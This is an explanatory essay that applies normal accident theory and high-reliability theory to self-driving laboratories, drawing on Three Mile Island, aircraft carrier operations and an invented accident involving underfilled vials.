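# Normal accident theory and high-reliability theory applied to self-driving laboratories

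## Self-driving laboratories and two theories of accidents

A self-driving laboratory is a laboratory in which software uses the results of earlier experiments to choose the next one, and machines carry it out. Chemists, materials scientists and biologists build them to search for things such as catalysts, battery electrolytes and enzymes, where there are far more possible recipes than a person could try at the bench. Some researchers prefer the name closed-loop laboratory, because each result feeds back into the next choice. A campaign is a series of experiments that one loop runs towards one goal.

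Self-driving laboratories handle furnaces, reactive chemicals and sometimes living cells, often at night with nobody in the room. Social scientists and engineers have argued since about 1980 over whether an organization can run hazardous machinery for years without a serious accident, mostly with nuclear reactors, aircraft and chemical plants in mind. Two theories have dominated the argument. Normal accident theory holds that serious accidents will eventually happen in certain systems whatever the staff do, while high-reliability theory holds that some organizations avoid them by the way they work.

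### One turn of the loop

The University of California, Berkeley and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory jointly operate the A-Lab, which makes inorganic powders. Software first chooses the ingredients, their proportions, the furnace temperature and the heating time. It starts by proposing up to five recipes for each target compound, according to Tobias and Wahab (2025) in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*. A program then translates the recipe into commands that particular machines can execute. Robots dispense the powders into crucibles and load the crucibles into a furnace, where the powders react. An X-ray diffractometer, which identifies crystals by the way they scatter X-rays, measures the product. Software interprets the scan to determine which compounds are present and whether the target is among them. It then updates its model of which recipes give which products and chooses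 the conditions for the next experiment.

Each handover in this sequence can fail in its own way. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) makes this point about a larger loop, in which an "AI scientist" also forms its own hypotheses, but its examples apply equally well to the smaller loop described here. A program may compile a sound experimental design incorrectly for the instrument. A robot may issue the intended command and then fail physically. The statistical analysis may be correct but answer the wrong question.

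The planner chooses which conditions to try next. It is usually a Bayesian optimization algorithm, which *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes as the most widely adopted method. The algorithm fits a probabilistic model to the results so far, scores the untried conditions by how good or how informative they are likely to be, and picks the one with the highest score. An AI agent built on a large language model may stand between the researcher and the planner, or replace the planner. Agents reduce the amount of special-purpose code a laboratory needs. King notes that they also make mistakes more serious, because a wrong command to a physical laboratory can break equipment or create a hazard, whereas a false sentence is merely undesirable.

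Orchestration software sits between the planner and the machines. It schedules instruments, robots and samples and passes commands between them. One such program, AlabOS, requires every task to reserve all the equipment it needs before starting, so that no two tasks use the same robot arm at once.

Lee and colleagues distinguish two broad hardware layouts. In a compact system, pumps, valves, reactor and detector form a single device, and samples barely move. In a station-based system such as the A-Lab, separate stations weigh, heat and measure samples, and robots carry the samples between them. Station-based systems are easier to expand but need more software to coordinate the stations. They can also become large. Tobias and Wahab describe a German line that makes thin-film solar cells using 150 automated instruments of 37 types.

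People remain part of the system too, though the vocabulary tends to hide them. "Closed-loop" means without human intervention, but Canty, Bennett and colleagues, in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, point out that the term often leaves restocking and maintenance out of account. Staff also set the goal and repair what breaks. When a rack jams or a sample spills in the A-Lab at night, the work halts, and a graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack alert, logs in from bed, looks through the cameras and tries to fix it, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

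### Automation and autonomy

An automated system repeats a fixed procedure, while an autonomous system chooses what to do next. A machine that pipettes the same liquid into hundreds of wells, regardless of what they turn out to contain, is automated. King considers a system autonomous once the selection and interpretation of experiments are joined with the machinery in one feedback loop.

Automation and autonomy need not be in the same building. In 2024 a team led by Philip Romero, then at the University of Wisconsin, reported on a software agent that chose which enzyme variants to make. The robots of a commercial "cloud laboratory", which runs experiments for remote customers, made and tested them. The robots were ordinary automation, and the agent provided the autonomy by choosing the variants. According to Tobias and Wahab, the agent searched less than 2% of the possible combinations and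 found enzymes that stayed stable at temperatures at least 12°C higher than the starting ones.

Tobias and Wahab rate self-driving laboratories on a five-level scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars. Most current laboratories are at Level 3, which means that they complete cycles of experiments by themselves and need a person only for anomalies. By mid-2025 at least one had reached Level 4, at which the system also revises the hypotheses that a scientist gave it, but none had reached Level 5, at which it would need only a high-level research goal. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (November 2026), Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues again put a few platforms, including the A-Lab, at Level 4.

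Comparing these numbers takes some care because they come from different scales. On King's proposed six-level scale, a system that picks and runs experiments within a predefined question is at Level 3, while a Level 4 system must formulate its own subsidiary questions across a broad domain. In King's view, the instruments, materials and permitted actions of present systems are still largely fixed in advance.

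Work in 2026 has pushed those limits. Scientific American reports that an OpenAI agent connected to Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory tested more than 36,000 different reactions over several rounds and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40% compared with a published benchmark. In October, *Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, presented a system that develops the robot skills, device controls and workflows a new experiment needs, whereas a normal self-driving laboratory can use only the capabilities it already has. In a demonstration, the system synthesized quantum dots (tiny light-emitting crystals) in 96 wells and 19 robotic stages. Researchers set the goals and approved the plans.

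Self-driving laboratories have improved much less at handling faults than at choosing experiments. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes robust recovery from faults as still immature. When current platforms detect a problem, even a minor one, they generally shut everything down, and Lee and colleagues know of none that can clean up a spill or reroute a sample unaided. This gap matters more for analyzing accidents than a laboratory's level of autonomy does, because accidents begin in the anomalies that these systems still leave to people.

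### Three Mile Island and the normal accident

On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to a reactor's steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Emergency pumps started, but the valves in their lines were shut, and tags on the control panel covered the lights that showed this. The operators took about eight minutes to find and open the valves, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*. Meanwhile, a relief valve on the reactor's own cooling loop had opened to release pressure and stuck open, while a panel light indicated that it had closed. Cooling water drained away. Working from indications that were correct but misleading, the operators followed their training and cut back the emergency injection of water, which made things worse. More than half the core melted. Perrow (2001), in *Accidents, Normal*, counts four failures, three of which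 had happened before, and argues that the staff would have handled any one of them easily on its own. He credits someone who arrived fresh about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest of the core.

The operators took much of the blame. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist of organizations, wrote a paper on the organizational side of the accident for the President's Commission that investigated it. He asked whether a plant built like this one could have avoided such an accident, even with a conscientious company and excellent staff, and concluded that it could not. His argument, set out in *Normal accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) and then in the book *Normal Accidents* (1984), rests on two properties of a system.

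Interactive complexity is the potential for parts of a system to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that are hard to see or understand at the time. For example, a bedroom heater trips a circuit breaker that also supplies the internet router, so someone in another room loses a phone call and blames the telephone company. Perrow contrasts an assembly line, where a failure in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end, with a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another and so links the two stages. He calls systems like the assembly line linear.

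A system is tightly coupled when it has so little slack that a disturbance in one part spreads before anyone can step in. Caramelizing sugar is tightly coupled because it can burn while the cook answers the door, whereas a stew can be left to simmer. In its summary, AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, emphasizes that a tightly coupled process must finish within a certain period once it starts. Many healthcare organizations are complex, but by that test only hospitals are also tightly coupled.

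Perrow's examples suggest that tight coupling and interactive complexity are separate properties. A dam is tightly coupled but linear. When a part fails, people may be unable to stop what follows, but they understand it. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Perrow listed criteria for each property and placed some two dozen kinds of system on a chart, and his theory applies in full only to those that score high on both. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper from the system-safety tradition, which treats accidents as failures of control over a whole system, disputes this separation. It holds that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity by definition, since both concern how strongly parts depend on one another.

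These two properties lead to a distinction between two kinds of accident. A component failure accident results from one failure, or a chain of failures, that unfolds in a foreseeable way. For example, a driver puts off replacing a worn tyre, the tyre bursts and the car leaves the road. A system accident results from several failures that interact in a way the designers did not anticipate. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* retells Perrow's example of the morning of a job interview. The coffee pot cracks, the car keys are locked indoors, the neighbour's car has a dead generator and the buses are on strike. Each failure is trivial and had a backup, and no single one explains the missed interview.

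Perrow calls an accident "normal" if it is inherent in the system, though he regards such system accidents as rare. He considers component failure accidents preventable and vastly more common. He does not count Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle or the Exxon Valdez oil spill as system accidents, because he finds large, avoidable mistakes by designers, managers and workers in each case. By the same standard, a fire in a self-driving laboratory would support his theory only if it came from an interaction that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

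### The opposite question

During the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, asked the reverse of Perrow's question: why do some organizations that run dangerous technology fail so rarely? They studied the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power station in California. Roberts proposed a rough test for what the group came to call a high-reliability organization, which was that it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. *It's time to step it up*, an article on safety investigations in healthcare, lists among the group's explanations overlapping competence and responsibility, room for testing and training, and a diversity of perspectives. Later writers condensed such findings into five principles. Perrow calls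 the result only a "somewhat competing" theory.

Perrow and the Berkeley researchers agree that interactive complexity and tight coupling together can produce a system accident. Perrow argues that no amount of care can rule one out, so one will eventually happen, while the Berkeley researchers think people can organize hazardous work well enough to prevent or contain such accidents.

Laboratories are a hard case for both theories. Perrow's chart puts universities and research firms among the complex but loosely coupled organizations, outside the complex and tightly coupled group he considers most prone to system accidents. He explains that in a university someone can stand in for an absent teacher, and a dean can delay or retract a mistaken decision. Ordinary laboratory work has similar slack, since a chemist who is unsure can stop, ask a colleague and resume later.

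Automation may take that slack away. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on autonomy and nuclear weapons, argues that automation can tighten the coupling between components and speed up events until people have little time, visibility or opportunity to intervene. Wu and colleagues write that self-driving laboratories rely on "tightly coupled" hardware and software, and that small disturbances can lead to cascading failures. Their example, though, is robot arms that engineers have hard-coded around exactly placed fixtures, which concerns tolerance for misplaced objects more than time. A laboratory that stops and waits for a student to wake up still has some slack in Perrow's sense, provided that the delay doesn't ruin whatever is in the furnace.

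Perrow remarks that universities value unexpected interactions, which are dangerous in a reactor. The organizations that the Berkeley group admired could not risk learning by trial and error, which is most of what a self-driving laboratory does.

Very little published work applies these theories to self-driving laboratories, and no study seems to have applied both in full. The closest safety paper, *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories*, compares their development with that of other autonomous technologies. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) applies normal accident theory to AI systems in general, and Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, investigates the social and technical sources of failure in systems from self-driving cars to medical chatbots. *High reliability safety in the laboratory*, an article in the trade magazine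 *MLO*, urges laboratories to think of themselves as high-reliability organizations, but it is about professionals who handle samples and chemicals every day.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that applying Perrow's normal accident theory to any particular use of AI requires an account of the interactions involved in that use. For self-driving laboratories, most of the information needed for such an account is in papers by the engineers who build them, and those papers are usually about throughput and downtime.

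## The case that accidents in closed-loop laboratories are inevitable

Perrow's argument for inevitability is short. Put in his own terms, largely as he gives them in *Accidents, Normal*, it runs as follows.

1. Every part of a system can fail. The parts include its design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment.
2. Because nothing is perfect, people add safeguards such as backups, buffers and alarms. These deal with the failures that somebody thought of.
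3. In an interactively complex system, two or more failures, perhaps quite small ones, will occasionally combine in a way that nobody thought of. The combination gets past the safeguards and baffles the operators.
4. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before the operators understand it.
5. A system with both properties will therefore have such an accident sooner or later, however rarely, and the cause lies in the system as a whole.

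Hardly anyone disputes that parts fail and that people add safeguards, so the argument depends mainly on the claim that designers cannot foresee every combination of failures. The number of possible combinations suggests why they cannot. The German solar-cell line has 150 instruments. Even if each could fail in only one way, there would be 11,175 possible pairs of failures and 551,300 possible sets of three. Nearly all of them would be harmless, and engineers do test for some multiple failures, but Perrow's argument requires only that a few harmful combinations go unidentified.

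In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1999) describes how the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, going up the Mississippi, scraped a submerged wreck that some charts showed in the wrong place. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked around a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. Nobody had designed a connection between the tank and the engine room, but they were close enough for oil to get from one to the other.

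Perrow writes that even in the most complex systems, the great majority of interactions are planned and visible. But he regards processes that transform materials as especially vulnerable, because operators often know what works without knowing why. By that reasoning, a self-driving laboratory is more vulnerable than a chemical plant, because it runs reactions for which nobody yet knows what works.

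### Rare but built in

Calling accidents "inevitable" describes the system, not how often they happen. Perrow compares this to death, which is normal even though each of us dies only once.

Suppose that a laboratory has one chance in 1,000 of a system accident in any year. Over ten years, its chance of an accident is about 1%, but the chance of at least one accident among a hundred such laboratories is 63%. Perrow's claim is likewise about a group of plants rather than any particular one. In 1981 he wrote that normal accidents were bound to happen "at some plant at some time". He also counted at least sixteen earlier serious accidents or near accidents in American nuclear power and expected about sixteen more within five years. His book *Normal Accidents* does not include such a forecast in its definition of a normal accident.

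An accident need not be a catastrophe. After the Bhopal disaster, US officials counted 17 chemical releases in the country over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because the other conditions for a disaster, such as the wind and a crowd nearby, did not coincide.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* quotes Shrivastava and colleagues, safety researchers who call the inevitability of accidents "immaterial for practical purposes" because the expected wait for an accident may be far longer than the system's working life. That argument works well for one small laboratory that will run for five years, but much less well for a funder with hundreds of laboratories or a company that plans to run the same design for decades.

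### Why good management does not remove the problem

Perrow concluded that even a conscientious company could not have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island, partly because no company can train operators for a combination of failures that nobody has imagined. The nuclear industry trained operators for the accidents its designers had anticipated, which generally had one main cause.

Warnings don't solve the problem either. Perrow's example is the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a relief valve stuck open in September 1977 and the operators cut back the emergency water, as the operators at Three Mile Island later did. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote memos urging the company to warn its other customers. The memos passed between departments for well over a year, and the company had still not sent the warning when the Three Mile Island accident happened.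 The President's Commission saw a failure of communication, but Perrow thought that everyone had done their job. The manager who held up the memo had other matters that looked more urgent, and it became clear only after the accident that he had ranked them wrongly. Some of the company's own experts had also believed that cutting back the water was correct. After the accident the company told plants to keep the water flowing, but within months this proved dangerous at another plant, and the rule went back to something close to the old one.

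The panel light at Three Mile Island showed what command the control system had sent to the valve, and nothing measured whether the valve had moved. Laboratory software has the same weakness wherever it logs a vial as delivered because the arm has finished its programmed movement. An engineer can add a sensor to check, but that adds another part that can fail. The operators at Three Mile Island noticed a sharp spike in pressure but dismissed it as an instrument fault, which was a reasonable guess because several instruments were faulty.

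Managers who replace worn parts early and calibrate often will have fewer small failures, and so fewer chances for two of them to interact. Perrow supported such precautions and denied only that they could eliminate system accidents.

### Central control and local judgement

Perrow also thought that tight coupling and complexity require opposite kinds of authority. In a tightly coupled system, events move fast and in a fixed order, and only the people at the top can see the state of the whole, so the system needs central control and prompt obedience. In a complex system, only the people nearest the equipment are likely to understand an odd combination of small failures, so they need the freedom to act on their own judgement. A system with both properties needs both kinds of authority at once, which Perrow considered difficult and perhaps impossible. He found that risky organizations usually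 favoured central control, partly because managers like to keep power. He saw no clear solution other than redesigning the system, which would make it considerably less efficient.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* gives a different version, in which centralizing an organization makes it less complex but more tightly coupled, and decentralizing does the reverse. This version describes what each form of authority causes, whereas Perrow described which form of authority complexity and tight coupling each require. Perrow's version is easier to apply to a laboratory.

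Orchestration software is an extreme form of central control. It tracks the queue, the position of every sample and the state of every instrument, and it can halt everything at once, but it has no information about anything the sensors do not measure. A technician at the bench may notice a vial that looks low, a squeaking gripper or a smell of solvent without knowing what the other stations are about to do.

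If the technician removes the suspicious vial, the software's record becomes wrong, and the software may send the arm to an empty slot or assign the next measurement to the wrong sample. Forbidding such interventions keeps the record accurate, but the technician then has to let a vial that looks wrong go into the heater. Designers can reduce this conflict by adding a button that pauses one station and notifies the scheduler, but the pause may leave other samples waiting where they should not.

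Problems are harder to diagnose at night because the person on call is at home. A student watching through a camera doesn't have the software's complete record and can't smell a problem as a technician in the lab could.

### Limited attention and rival interests

Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, tested both theories against the accidents and near misses of the US nuclear weapons system in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and judged that Perrow's explained them better. His disagreement with the high-reliability researchers is narrow. In a passage that *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes, he accepts as plausible their belief that well-designed organizations can make up for "well-known human frailties". But he gave two reasons for doubting that organizations can do so reliably enough.

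One reason is bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's term for how people make decisions with limited information and attention. *Accidents, Normal* connects this with organizations in which staff come and go and problems are matched to solutions almost at random. This description fits many university laboratories. When a doctoral student graduates, the laboratory may lose the only person who knows why the robotic arm pauses for two seconds at the furnace.

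The other reason is group interests. Sagan found that rivalries within and between organizations in the nuclear forces made training ineffective and often prevented people from learning from accidents. In a self-driving laboratory, the chemist wants data, the engineer is responsible for uptime, and the instrument's manufacturer has a reputation to protect. Each has a motive to record an odd event as a glitch and restart the queue.

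Hopkins (1999), in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that adding interest groups and power replaces Perrow's theory instead of extending it. If rivalry or inattention causes an accident, a better organization could have avoided it, so it was not a system accident by Perrow's definition. Sagan's reasons therefore support the somewhat different conclusion that real organizations will keep having accidents that an ideal one would prevent. The difference may not matter much to someone running a laboratory, but it matters a good deal to the dispute with high-reliability theory, whose supporters think organizations can change conditions such as rivalry and inattention.

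### A hypothetical accident

The following accident is invented, and tidier than a real one would be.

A laboratory is looking for conditions that raise the yield of a reaction in solution. Each vial should receive 10 ml of solvent, but the rubber pads on the robotic arm's gripper have worn, so it holds the dispensing tool slightly crooked and every vial ends up about 1 ml short. A balance weighs each vial after filling and should reject any that are underfilled. While the pads were wearing, however, the balance's readings drifted upwards by about the weight of the missing solvent, so the vials pass.

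With less solvent, the ingredients are more concentrated and react faster, so the detector measures an unusually high yield. The planner has no data on the missing solvent. It had just raised the temperature, so its model attributes the improvement to the higher temperature, and it schedules a repeat. The same gripper fills the vial, again with too little solvent, and the repeat also gives a high yield. The planner then moves on to hotter conditions.

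That night the hottest vial so far is on the heating block when a different task jams and ties up the arm for 40 minutes. The vial should have come off the block after ten minutes. It keeps heating, with less liquid in it than the recipe assumes, until the pressure bursts it and hot solvent sprays over the station. A student who had logged in a minute earlier would have seen normal weights, a block at its set temperature and the best yields of the campaign.

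| Fault | What would deal with it alone | Why that fails here |
|---|---|---|
| Worn gripper | The balance rejects the light vial | The balance reads too high |
| Drifting balance | Properly filled vials register as too heavy | The vials are light by about the same amount |
| Misleadingly high yield | A repeat gives an ordinary yield | The gripper underfills the repeat as well |
| Delay in the queue | The recipe leaves a margin for extra heating | Staff set the margin for full vials at lower temperatures |

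In an ordinary automated laboratory, the strange yield would have stayed in a file until a chemist looked at it and perhaps questioned it. In the closed loop, the optimizer used it to choose the next experiment. Because an optimizer searches for extreme results, a fault that makes a result look better leads it to run more experiments under similar conditions, while one that makes a result look worse usually leads it to try different conditions. Turner (2010) argued in *Normal Accidents of Expertise* that the production of expert knowledge in general was becoming more tightly coupled, because classical science worked to a long time horizon and much current expertise aims at immediate solutions. A self-driving laboratory can shorten that horizon to the time between two experiments.

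The story has two weaknesses as evidence for Perrow's theory. First, an independent cut-off that switched off the block after 15 minutes would have prevented the burst, and the engineer who fitted it would not have needed to foresee what the gripper, the balance or the planner would do. Safety engineers who call the theory needlessly pessimistic, as *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) does, have this sort of remedy in mind. Second, an accident is no longer unforeseeable once somebody has written it down. A laboratory could read about this accident and buy a second balance, but Perrow's claim concerns the accidents still missing after people have listed all those they can foresee.

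### Earlier uses of the theory for AI

Several researchers have applied Perrow's theory to AI, mostly with software, weapons and cars in mind. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, thought it plausible that many AI applications would be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power. Machine-learning systems are opaque, so operators cannot trace how an error arose, and many of these systems act too fast for anyone to step in. He also worried that people would fail to recognize near misses. In the invented laboratory, for example, every underfilled vial that did not burst was a near miss that looked like a success.

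Maas allows for two exceptions. The first is where a slow human institution stands between an algorithm's decision and its effect, as with software that advises courts on sentencing, so people have time to catch mistakes. Self-driving laboratories largely give up that protection because they are designed to turn decisions into physical actions without waiting for anyone. The second covers fields where everyone involved wants safe operation and so has reason to share lessons. Self-driving laboratories may benefit from this exception, but competition weakens it, since a company may keep quiet about an incident if the details would reveal how its system works.

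Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, added AI to Perrow's chart and concluded that a normal accident was "only a matter of time". They classed AI at the time as complex but loosely coupled, because few products fed one model's output into another, but they expected future models to become tightly coupled. Laboratories have since made this kind of connection, with a language-model agent instructing a planner that instructs robots. For cars, the paper suggested a screen that asks the user to confirm an action. This would also loosen the coupling in a laboratory, but someone would have to be awake to respond.

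However, they use the theory rather loosely. They say Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had outlined, although Perrow did not count it as a system accident. One of their AI examples is a child ordering toys through a voice assistant, which a designer could easily have foreseen.

Robert Williams and Roman Yampolskiy's *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* is more useful to someone with an actual laboratory to assess. They draw on both normal accident theory and high-reliability theory, and ask four things about any AI component:

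- how long its output takes to have an effect
- how well people can observe the system's state
- how often and how closely anyone is watching
- how easily an operator can correct a fault after finding it

The invented laboratory does fairly well on delay, since the vial heated for 40 minutes, and on correction, since anyone could have switched off the block. It does badly on the other two. At least in this example, speed was a smaller problem than the lack of visible warning signs.

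By 2026 people were applying the argument to laboratories themselves, and to how people test them. A language model may correctly identify a hazard, a planner may produce a sound protocol and a robot may carry it out exactly, but the laboratory can still fail because the three do not share the same information or assumptions about what is safe. In the example, the planner worked from a 10 ml vial and the scheduler from a recipe that could tolerate a delay, so testing either program alone would have found nothing wrong. This is a reason to test whole laboratories, and to retest them when someone changes a component. It does not establish Perrow's conclusion that accidents are inevitable, because a good test of the whole laboratory might well expose the mismatch.

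### The charge of hindsight

Critics complain that normal accident theory explains accidents only after they have happened. After almost any accident, investigators can find several small failures that combined, and can then declare the system complex. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, give two reasons to think the theory cannot be disproved: however long a system runs safely, it may still have a normal accident, and whether an accident was normal depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system.

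The explanation for the burst vial depends on what counts as part of the system. If the system is only the machines and their software, several faults interacted in a way no one had anticipated. But if it also includes the maintenance schedule, the accident begins to look like ordinary neglect, because somebody failed to replace worn pads and calibrate a balance.

Perrow responds by warning against hindsight. He calls most operator mistakes in normal accidents "retrospective errors", because they become errors only when the outcome is known. Investigators likewise search after an accident until they find a memo that can pass for a warning, and forget the thousands of similar memos that were not followed by accidents. The safety magazine HindSight (2020) describes the same bias, in which people who know how an accident ended think the signs should have been more obvious to those present than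 they were. Perrow adds that investigators blame a combination of conditions without checking the plants that had the same combination and ran safely.

This is a fair defence of the operators, but it does not make the theory easier to test. Silvast and Kelman concede this but still recommend teaching the theory. They argue that even if it is a truism, society does not act as if it were true and keeps building systems that will fail catastrophically.

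Perrow's own writing suggests that the theory is easier to test against evidence than some have claimed. He cites a study of chemical plants that measured complexity and coupling and supported his theory. When the year 2000 arrived, many computers failed over the date, but their failures stayed separate, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people, himself included, had thought. He also accepted that better organization and technical fixes had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. On this reading, an accident is inevitable only while the system remains both complex and tightly coupled.

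Not every accident in a complex, tightly coupled system is a normal accident. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 article on military software, describes how a Patriot missile battery failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia in 1991. A timing error in the software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long without a restart. The article criticizes both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers for beginning their analysis once a system is in use, after designers have made most of the decisions that affect its safety. Self-driving laboratories also run for long stretches without a break, and an accident in one of them caused by a known but uncorrected software error would not be evidence for Perrow's theory.

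A laboratory could make Perrow's theory easier to test by listing, before a campaign, the combinations of faults its staff consider possible. An accident caused by a combination on the list would count as preventable. If the combination was missing, the accident would support the theory, provided outsiders agreed that the staff had made a serious attempt at the list.

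## The case that these laboratories can be run as high-reliability organizations

The Berkeley researchers watched people do dangerous work to find out how it can go on with so few accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) describe following two nuclear aircraft carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, through training and across the Pacific.

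### On the flight deck

Conditions on an aircraft carrier seem likely to cause accidents. One officer told the researchers to imagine San Francisco Airport with a single short runway that rocks from side to side, live bombs scattered about, and a staff of 20-year-olds, half of whom have never seen a plane close up. Almost the entire crew changes about every forty months, and nobody aboard knows every task involved in launching and recovering the aircraft.

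Aircraft carrier crews have many people follow the settings of the machinery that stops landing planes. A hook on the plane snags a cable, and machinery below deck, which the Navy calls an arresting-gear engine, slows the plane. The crew must set each of four engines for the plane's weight and speed. If the setting is too heavy, the hook may tear off, and if it is too light, the plane can roll off the end of the deck. Separate teams in different compartments set the engines by hand, people at two other posts repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen people listen in. Experienced listeners ignore most of the talk but react almost instantly to anything that departs from the routine.

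By April 1987 the Enterprise had made 250,000 such landings, with about a million settings, and had no recorded case of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. Senior crew thought there had been six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in twenty years. From this, the researchers estimated a rate of about one in a million settings. The estimate depends on the crew's memories, but even a rate ten times higher would be remarkably low for work done by hand and in a hurry.

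Despite turnover on this scale, the Navy preserves knowledge through chief petty officers, long-serving specialists who move between similar ships, and through constant training in which nearly everyone teaches one job while learning another. Rochlin and his colleagues came to think that turnover even helped, because newcomers kept questioning procedures that a settled crew would have stopped noticing. A laboratory can lose knowledge when a doctoral student leaves, but it could keep some of it by employing permanent technicians and having departing students train their successors on the equipment.

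The carriers also had rival groups, the feature Sagan blamed for poor learning in the nuclear forces. Officers from different units bargained every day over the next day's flights. Each resisted demands that would endanger his own unit, and they went to a superior only when they could not agree. They competed for promotion, but they all gained if the ship did well, and the researchers rarely saw anyone hoard information.

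### Authority that moves

The Berkeley group answered Perrow's dilemma over central control and local judgement by arguing that an organization can switch between the two. An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but during flight operations events move too fast for the chain of command, and even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must halt flights immediately if he sees a danger. His superiors may criticize his judgement afterwards, but they do not punish him for a mistaken halt and often congratulate him publicly for a correct one.

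Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini generalized this in a 1991 paper that also drew on air traffic control. In routine periods, people follow rank and written procedure. When the tempo rises, authority passes to whoever has the most relevant skill, and colleagues may gather behind a busy controller to watch for anything the controller misses. In a recognized emergency, people take up roles they have rehearsed. The field calls the first shift, from rank to skill, "nested authority" (Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods, *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience*, 2022).

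This works as an answer to Perrow because centralized and decentralized authority can govern different decisions. A sailor who sees a loose hose can stop a launch without knowing the state of the whole ship, but restarting requires that wider view. In a self-driving laboratory, a technician who smelled solvent could halt the loop, but only someone who had checked the scheduler's record could restart it. The technician would leave the suspicious vial in place so that the record stayed correct. The halt would also have to turn off the heaters, since pausing every machine in its current state could leave a vial heating.

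Authority can move only if somebody notices that operations are no longer routine, which the operators at Three Mile Island had little chance to do. Junior staff must also be willing to speak up. In 2001 the American submarine Greeneville struck a Japanese fishing vessel. APSF (2003), a newsletter on patient safety in anaesthesia, points out that the sonar operator and another technician did not question their commanding officer, although their job descriptions required it. In its view, the submarine went from high to low reliability within hours.

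Some safety engineers also deny that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are tightly coupled, which would make them poor counterexamples to Perrow. Rochlin and colleagues themselves note that controllers deliberately stay far from the limits, for example by keeping planes five miles apart.

### The five principles in a laboratory

Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist, and Kathleen Sutcliffe did the most to condense these findings into five principles. They thought reliability depends on what people notice together and whether they can act on it. Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability* traces this idea, "collective mindfulness", to a paper they published with David Obstfeld in 1999. No self-driving laboratory seems to have adopted all five principles as a set, but engineers have built parts of several principles into these laboratories for their own reasons.

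Preoccupation with failure means treating any lapse as a possible sign of weakness elsewhere, and a near miss as a warning rather than proof that the safeguards work. *Organizing for Reliable Work* describes people who "assume that each day will be a bad day". People on the carriers listened constantly for deviations. A laboratory with this preoccupation would treat every unexplained outlier as a possible fault and keep it from the planner until somebody had explained it.

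Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *La Agente Óptima*, where a language-model agent ran a flow-chemistry platform for five days. The planner learned only from runs that passed the instrument's analysis. A supervising program would stop the campaign after five results in a row with no detectable product, since that would suggest a broken instrument. These rules catch results that look bad, but in the invented accident with the underfilled vials, the results looked excellent. A laboratory preoccupied with failure would therefore also hold back a record yield until it had reproduced it with a different gripper and balance.

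Reluctance to simplify means resisting the first convenient explanation. Organizations encourage it by rotating jobs, having staff check one another's work and hiring people with unusual backgrounds. Möller and colleagues saw the harm a simplification can do when the agent ran another platform, which mixes liquids and photographs a droplet to measure the angle at which it meets a surface. The program recorded every failure as 180°, a very bad result, so the planner treated each failed mixture as a bad recipe. One failure was a mixture that needed more ethanol than the equipment could supply, and the planner's next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol. Two others were promising mixtures that the camera could not measure because a backlight had shifted slightly.

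A researcher found the shifted backlight. The agent had no information about the shift, but it correctly treated failed measurements as missing data. Its new program retried a failed measurement up to twice, then logged the failure without giving the planner a value. That rule would not suit every laboratory. *Interpretable self-driving sputter epitaxy* (2026) describes a thin-film growth system that deliberately records failed runs as the worst value, which makes sense when unsuitable growth conditions cause the failure. Staff therefore need to know why a run failed before they decide what value, if any, to give the planner.

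Sensitivity to operations means keeping an up-to-date picture of the whole operation. No single person can do this on a carrier, so crews build the picture together over several voice channels, and some people in the combat centre simply watch others work. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) finds a similar need in laboratories, where many risks arise because a program proceeds without checking the devices' current state. For example, a machine that seals plates may still be hot after the program has finished with it.

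Software can check only what its sensors detect. According to *PREVENT* (2025), the distance and force sensors on mobile laboratory robots miss small hazards such as spills, and a robot may drop a vial without detecting it. So someone should walk round the room at fixed times and compare the benches with the software's record. The flow-chemistry platform already has a version of this check, in which an on-site technician must certify the vial layout before any chemistry begins.

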